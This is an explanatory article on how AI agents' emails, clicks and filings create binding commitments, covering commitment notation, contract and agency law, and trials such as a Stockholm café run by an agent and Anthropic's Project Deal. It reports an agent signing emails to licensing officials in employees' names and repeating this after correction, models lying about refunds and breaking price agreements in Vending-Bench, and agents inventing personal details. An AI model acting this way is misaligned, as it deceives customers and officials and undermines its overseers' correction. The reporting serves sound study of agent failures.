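# AI agent actions that create binding legal or social commitments

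## What a commitment is and how an AI agent can make one

AI agents are programs built on language models that take actions for someone, such as sending email, shopping on websites, booking travel and filling in forms. When an agent deletes a file, it changes a computer system, and the file's owner can restore it from a backup without asking anybody. But if the agent replies "yes, we'll take it" to a supplier, it changes what someone owes, even though it has only added a message to a sent folder. Deleting that message doesn't undo this, because the supplier has already read it.

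An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are single instructions such as a click, a web request or an email. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the party it deals with (a shop, a landlord, a court, sometimes another AI agent) is the counterparty. A commitment is an obligation that one party owes another, usually specifying what is owed, under what condition and by when. It is a legal commitment if a court or public authority will enforce it or attach consequences to it, as with a purchase order or a tax return. It is a social commitment if others rely on it and breaking it damages trust or standing, as with a promise to send a colleague some notes. Many commitments are both, and computer scientists often use "social commitment" for both kinds.

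When an AI agent's action creates a commitment, it matters whom the commitment binds, whether anyone could have recognised it from the action alone, and what it would take to undo it.

### An order for fifty chairs

Computer scientists had a notation for all this long before language models could shop. It comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners deal with one another and none controls the rest. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, write a commitment with four places:

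C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

If the condition (the "antecedent") comes true, the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the content (the "consequent"). *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) gives an older version that also includes a "context group", the marketplace, firm or society whose rules apply and which settles disputes between the two parties. On eBay, for instance, the context group is eBay itself, which can suspend a winning bidder who doesn't pay.

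Suppose an office needs 50 chairs by Friday and leaves the purchase to an AI agent. On Monday a supplier emails an offer: 50 chairs for €2,000, delivered by Friday, if the office confirms today. In the notation, the offer creates

C(supplier, office, office confirms on Monday, 50 chairs arrive by Friday)

The AI agent replies "yes, we'll take it". The condition is now true, so the supplier owes the chairs with no "if" attached; the technical term is that the commitment is "detached". The same four words create a second commitment, which runs the other way:

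C(office, supplier, 50 chairs arrive by Friday, office pays €2,000)

The AI agent appears in neither formula. It wrote the message, and the office owes the money.

*Tosca* (2017) specifies commitments in a language called Cupid, which has a different term for missing each of the two deadlines. If Monday passes without a reply, the supplier's commitment expires and nobody has done anything wrong. If the office confirms but Friday passes without chairs, the supplier has violated the commitment. A violation can also be the condition of another commitment, as when the supplier's terms promise customers a discount on their next order if the chairs come late. Chopra and Singh call this compensation. They note that these commitments can't be chained forever and that at some point the only recourse is the surrounding context, such as the local courts.

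Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations that parties can perform on a commitment. For the supplier's commitment to deliver, they look like this:

| Operation | Who performs it | In the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The supplier sends the offer |
| Discharge | Normally the debtor, by bringing about the content | 50 chairs arrive by Friday |
| Cancel | The debtor, subject to the agreed terms | The supplier writes that no chairs will come |
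| Release | The creditor, or the context | The office writes that it no longer needs them |
| Delegate | The old debtor, the new one or the context, depending on the account | A second supplier takes over the delivery |
| Assign | The creditor, or the context | The office passes its claim to a sister company |

### Why undoing takes the other side

Cancel and release both remove the commitment from the record, but they leave the debtor in different positions. Singh makes cancelling subject to a policy, which can range from "never" to "at will", and regards the clauses for revoking a commitment as no less important than the conditions for satisfying it. If the supplier's terms let customers withdraw until Wednesday, the office can withdraw on Tuesday and owe nothing. Without such a term, an office that cancels has only announced its breach in advance. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent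 systems* counts a debtor as compliant only if it discharges every detached commitment, and for that purpose groups cancelling with violating.

The debtor can perform the commitment or break it, but only the creditor or the context, such as a marketplace or a court, can release the debtor from it. An office that regrets a commitment its AI agent made by email therefore has to ask the supplier to release it, find a term that allows withdrawal, or persuade some authority to set the deal aside, none of which it can do from inside its own systems.

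Language models do not reliably keep track of who can release them from a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, put six models through scripted workplace chats in which an assistant promises a colleague to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and someone then calls it off. Only the colleague who asked, someone she names, or someone authorised by the operator's policy has what they call standing to release the promise. When there was no policy and another colleague of equal rank directly told the model to drop the task, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%, mostly without asking anyone. Some of this is forgetting, because the same two models also dropped 31% and 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. The small Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite fault and still did the task in 69% of runs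 after the colleague it had made the promise to cancelled it.

A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel raised gpt-6.1-sol's strict accuracy from 50% to 81%, but smaller models still acted on promises that had already been called off. The tasks were simulated office chores with no outside company involved, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an AI agent would mishandle a real purchase. The results do suggest that some current models don't consider who is entitled to cancel a commitment.

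A commitment becomes harder to undo as the counterparty comes to rely on it, even though the formula for it stays the same. Reliance means that the counterparty has acted on the commitment and would lose by its withdrawal. Cancelling the chair order within five minutes may cause the supplier no loss, but three days later the supplier may have bought stock, hired a van and turned away another customer. Withdrawal can also affect other people's commitments. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes how a project manager plans further commitments once participants fulfil the earlier ones, so one broken promise near the start can leave several people unable to keep theirs.

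Reliance can also have legal effects. Common-law courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in return, which lawyers call consideration. American courts make an exception, called promissory estoppel, when the promisor should have expected the other person to act on the promise, the person did act on it, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A promise made for nothing in return can therefore begin as a social commitment and become a legal one because the other person acted on it.

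### Saying as doing

The standard explanation of how four words in an email can create a debt goes back to the philosopher John Austin, who argued that speaking is a form of action. Chopra and Singh illustrate his idea with a judge who declares a couple married and so brings the marriage about rather than reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a rough test, which is that a speech act can be performed by saying that one is performing it. Promising passes this test, but convincing does not, since the listener may remain unconvinced. John Searle, who classified speech acts in the 1970s, used the name "commissives" for those that commit the speaker to doing something. A commissive need not contain the word "promise", and "will do" or "we'll take it" is enough.

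Which speech act a message performs depends on convention, so commitments are hard to recognise from the text alone. In Chopra and Singh's example, a merchant's price quote typically counts as an offer to sell at that price, while a stock quote only reports the price of the last trade. How long an offer stands also varies by convention. In Singh's later essay, a business supply quote may stand for 30 days, but an airline fare may stand for only a minute. Courts, however, often treat a merchant's bare quotation as an invitation to negotiate rather than an offer.

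Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories into four main types, which trace the obligation to a special power of the promisor, a convention, the expectations that the promise raises, or a joint commitment. The choice of theory matters more than usual when software writes the promise. If a promise binds because someone willed it to, it is awkward that the office's manager never thought about these chairs. *Promising* (Scanlon 1998) describes, alongside the conventionalist view, the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. That view reduces the difficulty, because the supplier has the same expectations whether a person or software typed the reply.

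### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

Under contract law, a contract ordinarily forms when one party accepts another's offer, meaning a proposal definite enough that the other party needs only to agree. Chopra and Singh's notation treats the supplier as committed from the moment of the offer, whereas in common-law countries a supplier can generally withdraw an offer until the buyer accepts, with some exceptions. Under the common-law rule, the AI agent's acceptance therefore binds both the supplier and the buyer, either of whom could have withdrawn until then.

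A reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer, not an acceptance. If the AI agent had written "yes, for €1,800", its reply would, in common law, normally have ended the original offer and left the supplier free to refuse. After a few counter-offers, the parties can easily lose track of which terms are still on offer. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design in which each commitment record includes the version of the terms that the parties have proposed or agreed.

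An office can be bound to buy chairs it never wanted, because courts generally apply an objective test. They judge words and conduct by what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have understood, regardless of the office's private intention. The textbook American case is Lucy v. Zehmer, decided in Virginia in 1954. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later insisted that it had been a joke between drinkers, but the court held him to the sale because the buyer had reasonable grounds to take him seriously. However, a counterparty who knows that the other side does not mean what it appears to say cannot hold it to those words.

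Singh reaches a similar position from computer science. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, he argues, the commitment exists whether or not either of them believes in it. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, though it has no goal of boarding them all. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who did much of the early work on social commitment, instead required both debtor and creditor to know that the creditor has the promised outcome as a goal. Singh responded with the example of a letter offering a student a research post. In his view, the letter commits the sender as soon as it is in the mail, before the student knows about it.

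Under the objective approach, an AI agent's email means what a reasonable supplier would take it to mean, so nobody has to settle the hard question of whether a language model intends anything. For the office to be bound, the email must still count as the office's.

### Authority

Chopra and Singh list as a design error any message in which one party creates a commitment that makes someone else the debtor. In their example, a bookseller tells a customer that a rival bookseller will supply her book. The fix is for the rival to agree beforehand to accept such instructions. An AI agent that writes "we'll take it" for an office also makes someone else the debtor, so something earlier has to connect the office to the agent's words. For human assistants, the law of agency makes that connection through three ideas.

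An agent has actual authority when the principal has actually given it the power to bind them, either expressly or by implication from express instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who is allowed up to $100 to send a document overnight. The assistant may choose the courier but may not spend $150.

An agent has apparent authority to bind its principal when a counterparty can reasonably infer that authority from what the principal has said or done. If an office has paid for its purchasing assistant's last six orders without complaint, the supplier can probably rely on the seventh, even if the office cut the assistant's budget the day before without telling the supplier.

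Ratification is the principal's later approval, in words or conduct, of an unauthorised act. An office that discovers an unauthorised order of chairs, then unpacks and uses them, has very likely ratified the order.

These rules assume that the assistant is a person. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) quote the American Law Institute's definition of agency, under which one person agrees that another person shall have the power to affect his or her legal relations. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software and fit this definition badly. For example, a human assistant who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150 can owe the principal the extra $50. A program has no money and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit, so the loss must fall on the principal, the counterparty or the company behind the software. American statutes instead have special rules for "electronic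 agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step.

It is also not always clear where a program's authority ends. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A natural implied instruction would be to get groceries at the best price, but they point out that just after a bird flu outbreak, it may be unclear whether to pay far more for eggs or go without.

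### Five routes to a commitment

Few commitments look as much like a contract as the chair order. An AI agent can make one, or change what its principal owes, by any of these routes:

- Accepting terms: it ticks a box or presses "I agree" on the way to something else, and its principal may take on a contract that no human has read.
- Agreeing a deal: it settles a price, a quantity or a date with a counterparty, by email, in a chat or through a marketplace.
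- Filing a form: it submits a document to a court, a tax office or a registry, often with a declaration that the contents are true.
- Promising in a message: a company's chatbot tells a customer that a refund is available, and the customer spends money on the strength of it.
- Letting time run out: it does nothing while a free trial turns into a paid subscription or the last day for an appeal goes by.

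A log of an agent's tool calls may record an acceptance only as a click at some position on a screen, without the terms the agent accepted. If the agent makes a commitment by letting a deadline pass, there may be no tool call to record.

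## Two trials with real counterparties: a Stockholm café and an office marketplace

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. Human baristas make the coffee, while Mona orders the stock, sets the menu and deals with suppliers, customers and city officials. Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them what it calls "real tools and real money".

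People at Andon Labs made the first big deal themselves, signing the lease before they gave the premises to Mona, according to Lukas Petersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The company also put up 300,000 kronor, about $28,000. According to the Associated Press report *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), Mona was told to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details alone, and ask for new tools if it needed them.

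Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini at the time, turned the lease into a task list that included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, opened accounts with wholesalers, advertised on LinkedIn and hired two baristas after interviewing them. PYMNTS, in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, also reports two deals with customers. One man paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away. A startup paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it for three months.

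### What the café owes, and to whom

The table lists the main commitments. The last column gives the usual ways to get out of such deals, but the actual terms may be stricter.

| Commitment | Counterparty | Duration | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity contract | Power company | Three years, reportedly at a fixed price | A termination clause, or the company's consent |
| Supplier orders | Wholesalers and bakeries | Until delivery and payment | Cancel in time, if the supplier agrees |
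| 300 prepaid coffees | The buyer, and in practice anyone holding a code | Until people have used the codes | Repay the buyer and disappoint the holders |
| Renamed pastry | A startup | Three months | Wait, or return part of the fee |
| Application for outdoor seating | The police | Until a decision, then under the permit's conditions | Correct or withdraw it |
| Emails about an alcohol licence | The licensing department | No fixed end | Tell the officials who really wrote them |
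| Two jobs | The baristas | As long as the employment lasts | Notice under Swedish employment law |

Mona is not a party to any of these. According to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*, the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator, so the suppliers presumably list Vectorview as their customer. Andon Labs formally employs the baristas.

The electricity contract may be the hardest item in the table to leave, though it looks the most routine. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* also mentions its three-year term, which is long for this business. When a reporter visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a wall screen showed that 93.8% of the starting money was gone, though much of it had been spent on one-time setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't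 turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded its takings. If Andon Labs closed the café after a year, about two years of the contract would remain.

The contract has also outlasted the model that arranged it. Between the opening and the June visit, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. A barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, found the new version of Mona much fussier about stock. Every existing agreement stayed in place, because counterparties such as the power company have contracts with the business, whatever software it uses. GPT-5.5 therefore took over commitments that another company's model had made, and it had information about them only from whatever records Mona had kept.

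Prepaid coffees are easy to overlook for a different reason. The bank balance rises by $952 on the day the customer pays, but it doesn't show that the café still owes 300 coffees. Once the buyer has given the codes away, he can't simply return them, and refunding him would leave strangers with codes that no longer work.

The pastry deal depends on the café continuing to sell the pastry. During the June visit, probably still within the startup's three months, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (Kenh14, 2026), a secondhand Vietnamese account of the November visit, cites a barista who said Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food over the summer to avoid waste. The naming deal may have ended by then. Still, an agent that cuts pastries to save money needs to check whether it has sold the name of one, because the order form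 won't show this.

### Orders that dropped out of memory

Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times, and each time it had to place an expensive emergency order through a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., which meant a barista came in on his day off. On other days Mona missed the bakeries' cut-off, so the staff took sandwiches off the menu. The wholesaler's offer of a normal delivery expired, as the chair supplier's would have at the end of Monday, and the café paid more elsewhere, but no one broke a contract.

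Mona also made the opposite mistake, placing ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours and wasting $106 in delivery fees. Any one of those orders would look sensible in a log, so someone would notice the problem only by reading them together. By then the café has ten purchases to pay for or cancel.

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the ordering problems on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, Mona has no memory of placing it. This is a problem for an agent that makes commitments over weeks or months, because it may act as though it never made an agreement that the counterparty can prove.

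The same weakness affected promises that involved no supplier. Mona booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. The company had earlier given an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, along with $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to Business Today (2026). Luna forgot a staff rule. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that, after someone reminded Luna of the attendance policy it had written, it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Staff can reasonably plan around such a policy because it sets out how the employer will treat them, but this is hard to do if the manager applies it only when somebody brings it up.

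When Mona noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY", asking them to cancel or change the order. This was right in one respect, since only the supplier could grant the release. But it also makes work for the supplier, who has to read the emails, find the order and perhaps stop a van. A supplier who agrees out of goodwill may be slower to agree the next time.

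### Letters to the police and the licensing office

Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through an online service run by the police. The service did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use, so no human had to log in. Mona attached a sketch of the seating that it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually obtained the permit.

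When an office or company requires a personal identity check through BankID, an AI agent has to fetch a human, which incidentally gives that person a chance to review what the agent is about to submit. Without such a check, the agent can submit it alone. Nobody designed these requirements with AI agents in mind, so whether a check is required doesn't depend on the size of the commitment. For example, the police received an invented drawing of a public pavement that no human had looked at.

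The emails about the alcohol licence are more serious. Mona wrote to the licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again under a different colleague's name. This resembles the error in Chopra and Singh's bookseller example. The officials had reason to think that the named employee vouched for the statements in each email, but that employee hadn't written them.

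Emailing the licensing department was part of Mona's job, so a monitor that checked only the type of action would have missed the problem, which was the name in the signature. The repetition is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to control an agent by correcting it. Mona changed the name but continued the practice, so it either had not generalised the correction or no longer had it in memory when it next wrote.

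### Did the suppliers agree to this?

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the day after Andon Labs published its account. He finds the stories amusing until the agent uses up the time of people who never opted into the experiment, such as the police officer who received the invented sketch and the suppliers who received the "EMERGENCY" emails. He considers it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" and wants experimenters to keep a human in the loop for any outgoing action that affects someone else.

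Andon Labs says the café is meant to reveal how AI agents fail before companies let them operate without oversight, and is not a commercial venture. Hanna Petersson told AFP that AI will be a large part of the job market and that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise before that happens (The Express Tribune, 2026). The two workers Luna hired in San Francisco have guaranteed pay and full legal protection as employees of Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026), and the company's stated principle is that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

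That addresses a different complaint from Willison's. The protections cover the baristas and shop workers, who knew they were working for an AI, but not a wholesaler or a licensing official. This seems acceptable for the wholesaler, since suppliers regularly get muddled orders from human customers and can charge for late changes or drop a customer who causes too much trouble. But the police can't turn an applicant away for being difficult.

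Under Willison's remedy, a person at Andon Labs would have held back each outgoing email, and the company would still have learned that Mona tried to order ten times in two days and to sign as a colleague. It would have lost some evidence about how outsiders respond and how uncaught errors compound. That evidence is valuable, but outsiders bore part of the burden of producing it. Most of what the public knows about the café's first weeks comes from Andon Labs' own account, which is good evidence that these failures can happen but weak evidence of how often they would happen elsewhere.

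### Project Deal: one real market and three copies

The other trial had volunteers on both sides of every deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the AI company ran among employees of its San Francisco office in December 2025. Sixty-nine people took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the instructions for that person's Claude agent.

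The agents then met in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. The software picked them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language with no fixed protocol and never went back to their humans for approval.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one run was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods afterwards. Participants could watch two of the runs on Slack, but Anthropic told them which run was real only after they had filled in a survey about all four.

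In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service.

Across all four runs the agents completed 782 deals, 596 of which obliged nobody to do anything. Agents in the non-binding runs posted the same kinds of listings and closed with the same kinds of phrases as agents in the binding one. This clearly shows that an agent's action alone doesn't reveal whether it has created a commitment. "$65 it is!" committed the parties to trade a broken folding bicycle in one market and committed nobody in another, because Anthropic had decided to honour only the first.

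The 186 deals held because of arrangements Anthropic made beforehand. When it recruited the participants, it promised that they would get to carry out the exchanges their agents agreed on. It also handled the payments, so no buyer could take the goods and fail to pay. After the experiment, each person received a gift card for $100, plus the value of what their agent had sold and minus the value of what it had bought. Anthropic thus acted as Singh's context group, the body whose rules apply to both sides. The participants were also colleagues who would see one another at work the next day. Under these conditions, nobody had to ask whether a court would have enforced a sale agreed between two programs, such as that of a used snowboard.

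This makes Project Deal weak evidence about markets between strangers. It shows that when the organiser has settled enforcement and payment in advance and the typical item costs $12, agents can reach agreements that people are content to carry out. In a footnote on the missing approval step, Anthropic says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world. It also says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people don't exist yet. That is too strong, because the American statutes on electronic agents already provide part of such a framework.

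The choice of model affected what people would have owed. In the mixed runs, Opus sold the broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across items that sold at least twice, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Of 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce. A principal who finds a finished deal reasonable may therefore still have gotten worse terms than a better agent would have negotiated.

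### A snowboard, a dog and some ping-pong balls

One participant came to collect his goods and found that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was rather impressed that Claude had guessed his taste so accurately from a short interview. The purchase was plainly a mistake for the buyer, but the seller had simply offered a snowboard and agreed on a price with the buyer's agent, and could not have known from the exchange that the buyer had no use for it. Asking the buyer before the deal closed would have caught the mistake in seconds. Once it had closed, he depended on the seller's willingness to take the board back.

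Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. A second agent accepted, and during their long exchange it apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving to a new home, and mentioned a story about a chair. Claude had made these details up. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online instead of speaking as someone's AI agent. The two agents agreed on a date, and the humans and the dog met that day.

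No money changed hands for the day with the dog, and a court would be unlikely to take an interest, so this was a social commitment. It may also have required more of the two people than any other deal, since they had to give up a day and trust each other with an animal. Invented details, such as the seller having moved house, matter more here than in a sale of ping-pong balls, because someone lending out her dog might well base her decision on them. The inventions did no harm between colleagues, but Anthropic notes that they illustrate the risks of running such a system outside an experiment without further safeguards.

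A participant called Mikaela had told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent offered $3 for a bag of 19 ping-pong balls and got them. This is a better example of an agent staying within its authority than the snowboard purchase, because Mikaela had set both the purpose and the spending limit. Anthropic keeps the balls in the office on Claude's behalf.

### Refunds that never arrived

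The people in Project Deal kept the promises their agents had made, whereas the agent in Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, has to keep its own. The model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest and answers customers' refund requests. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

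Claude Opus 4.6 did very well at this, partly by breaking its word. It finished with about $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs published the details on 5 February 2026 in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench – Not Just a Helpful Assistant*, which is summarised by Claude World, a site for users of Anthropic's models. When a simulated customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed to pay but then decided not to. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* quotes its reasoning that "every dollar matters". Inc. puts the sum at $3.50. Andon Labs listed "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's faults.

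The only sign of the breach in a log would be a missing payment, so someone reading just the model's polite emails would conclude that the customer had been looked after. The benchmark also gives the model a clear incentive to withhold refunds, because each one withheld adds directly to the single number used to rank it.

This failure differs from the café's. Mona lost track of its orders, and the models that Wei and colleagues tested sometimes dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Better memory would help with those problems but not with this one, because Opus 4.6 was aware of its promise and weighed keeping it against $3.50.

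Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several models operate competing simulated vending machines and can email one another. In the summer of 2026 it pitted Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 joined or proposed agreements to coordinate prices and broke 11 of them across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds. Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182.

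The truces were agreements between competitors to keep prices up. Such agreements are illegal in the United States, no court would enforce them, and customers gain when somebody breaks one. The 11 broken truces suggest that the model's promises to business partners are unreliable, but an honest agent would have broken none because it would never have agreed to any. The withheld refunds are a better measure of harm because the customers had done nothing wrong.

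A model can also do well without cheating. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in an earlier Arena test without deceiving anyone. Claude Fable 5 was the only model in its group to start price-fixing, and it finished behind both of its rivals, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to real customers. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors, apparently to avoid bad consequences. Some of its reasoning concerned what penalties the simulation might contain, and Andon Labs notes that a model can reason its way into misconduct if it concludes that no real people are affected. A model that cheats a simulated customer might therefore refund a real one. But it might also withhold a refund from a real customer it mistakes for a simulated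 one, because an email asking for $3.50 back looks much the same in either case.

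## Who is bound when software makes the contract

As far as anyone has reported, no principal in either trial refused to pay for what an AI agent had agreed to. Suppose the office from the earlier example tells its AI agent to buy up to 100 chairs, but the agent emails a supplier an order for 1,000 at €40 each. The supplier accepts and delivers. The office expected to owe at most €4,000 and refuses to pay the €40,000 invoice. The limit of 100 appeared only in the agent's instructions, which the supplier never saw.

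The office could argue that no human ever decided to buy 1,000 chairs, or that the order wasn't really the office's because the agent disobeyed its instructions. American legislation rules out the first defence and leaves much of the second to judges.

### What the American statutes settle

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for states to enact. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

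Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic messages, without an individual reviewing or acting. An AI agent that emails orders easily fits this definition. The drafters assumed that programs could only work within their preset programming, but added that AI might one day produce programs able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition accordingly.

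The definition covers only actions that no human reviews. If an employee approves each order before it goes out, the order is much like one the employee typed, and the office can dispute only that employee's authority.

The office's first defence fails under Section 14. Two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, so it does not matter whether a person or a program accepted the order for the supplier. According to the drafters' comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. States enacted this section with few changes, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* follows it almost word for word.

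The second defence falls under section 9, which covers attribution, or when a program's act counts as a person's. An electronic record, such as an emailed order, is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The supplier may prove this by any means, such as a password or cryptographic key showing that the order came from the office's account and not from a hacker. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, so nobody can attribute the order to the machine.

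The comment gives three examples of purchase orders that count as the buyer's: one typed by the buyer, one typed by an employee with authority, and one issued by a computer that the buyer has programmed to reorder goods when stock data falls within particular parameters. The buyer wanted or had allowed all three, unlike the order for 1,000 chairs.

The introduction to UETA says more broadly that the actions of machines that people program and use will bind the user whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction, and the supplier's lawyer would quote this. The office's lawyer would respond that the same introduction leaves it to other law to decide whether a record is a particular person's. The supplier probably has the better argument, because the drafters also call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. Section 10 mainly protects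 a person who makes an error while dealing with a machine, and leaves most of the machine's errors to the general law of mistake.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar provision at 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h). A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The supplier must therefore still show that the order was legally attributable to the office. The court can still refuse enforcement for other reasons, such as fraud.

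Congress did not define "legally attributable". Section 7001(b) also leaves people's rights and obligations under other laws unchanged, apart from requirements that contracts be written, signed or on paper. A judge deciding whether the order was attributable to the office must therefore turn to state law. In nearly every state that means UETA, which refers the judge to the general law of contract and agency.

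### Whose order was it?

On the simplest view, the AI agent is the office's tool, and the office pays for all 1,000 chairs. Deborah DeMott defends this view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. She was the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, which makes her a difficult opponent for anyone who wants to apply that law to software. In the review *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) quotes her description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

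Like Desai and Riedl, DeMott argues that software is not legally an agent because it is not a person. On this view, its ability to work independently has no legal significance, so it doesn't help the office that its AI agent acted independently.

The best argument for the tool view is that the office was better placed than the supplier to prevent the loss. The office chose the software, wrote the instruction and could have put a €4,000 limit on the company card. If a private instruction could undo an order, a careful supplier would have to ask every AI agent for its instructions and would have no good way to check the answer.

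One objection to the tool view is that a language model, unlike an ordinary tool such as a typewriter, may exceed a limit for reasons that neither its user nor its maker can trace. A defender of the view can reply that the office should therefore supervise its agent or insure against mistakes. There seems to be little reason for the supplier to pay for the office's choice of an unreliable tool.

The tool view determines whose order it was, but the objective test still determines what the order meant. If the office has ten employees and bought two chairs last year, an order for 1,000 looks like a mistake whether a person or the software placed it, and a supplier who realised this could not hold the office to it.

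Courts would reach a different result if they treated the AI agent like a human purchasing assistant. An assistant with a limit of 100 chairs has no actual authority to buy 1,000. To hold the office to the full order, the supplier would have to show ratification or apparent authority. A supplier dealing with the office for the first time might be unable to show either, and could then enforce the order for at most 100 chairs.

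If a human agent makes a contract without authority and the principal isn't bound, the supplier can sue the agent, who normally gives an implied promise that he has authority. An AI agent can't pay damages, so the supplier would bear the loss. This is a strong reason not to apply the rules for human agents directly to AI, since the rules that protect principals are fair partly because the agent is also liable.

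DeMott still sees some role for agency law, suggesting that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when a business holds out a tool in its dealings with others. Mik doubts this is needed, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. She also argues that apparent authority makes sense only if the other party sees two entities, a principal and somebody acting for it. Someone who deals with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably sees only Amazon.

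Oddly, Mik's point implies that an office that disclosed its use of software could escape an oversized chair order more easily than an office that said nothing. The supplier sees only a customer if the order arrives from the office's usual purchasing address, but if the email is signed "AI purchasing assistant", a court might expect the supplier to wonder how much the assistant is allowed to spend.

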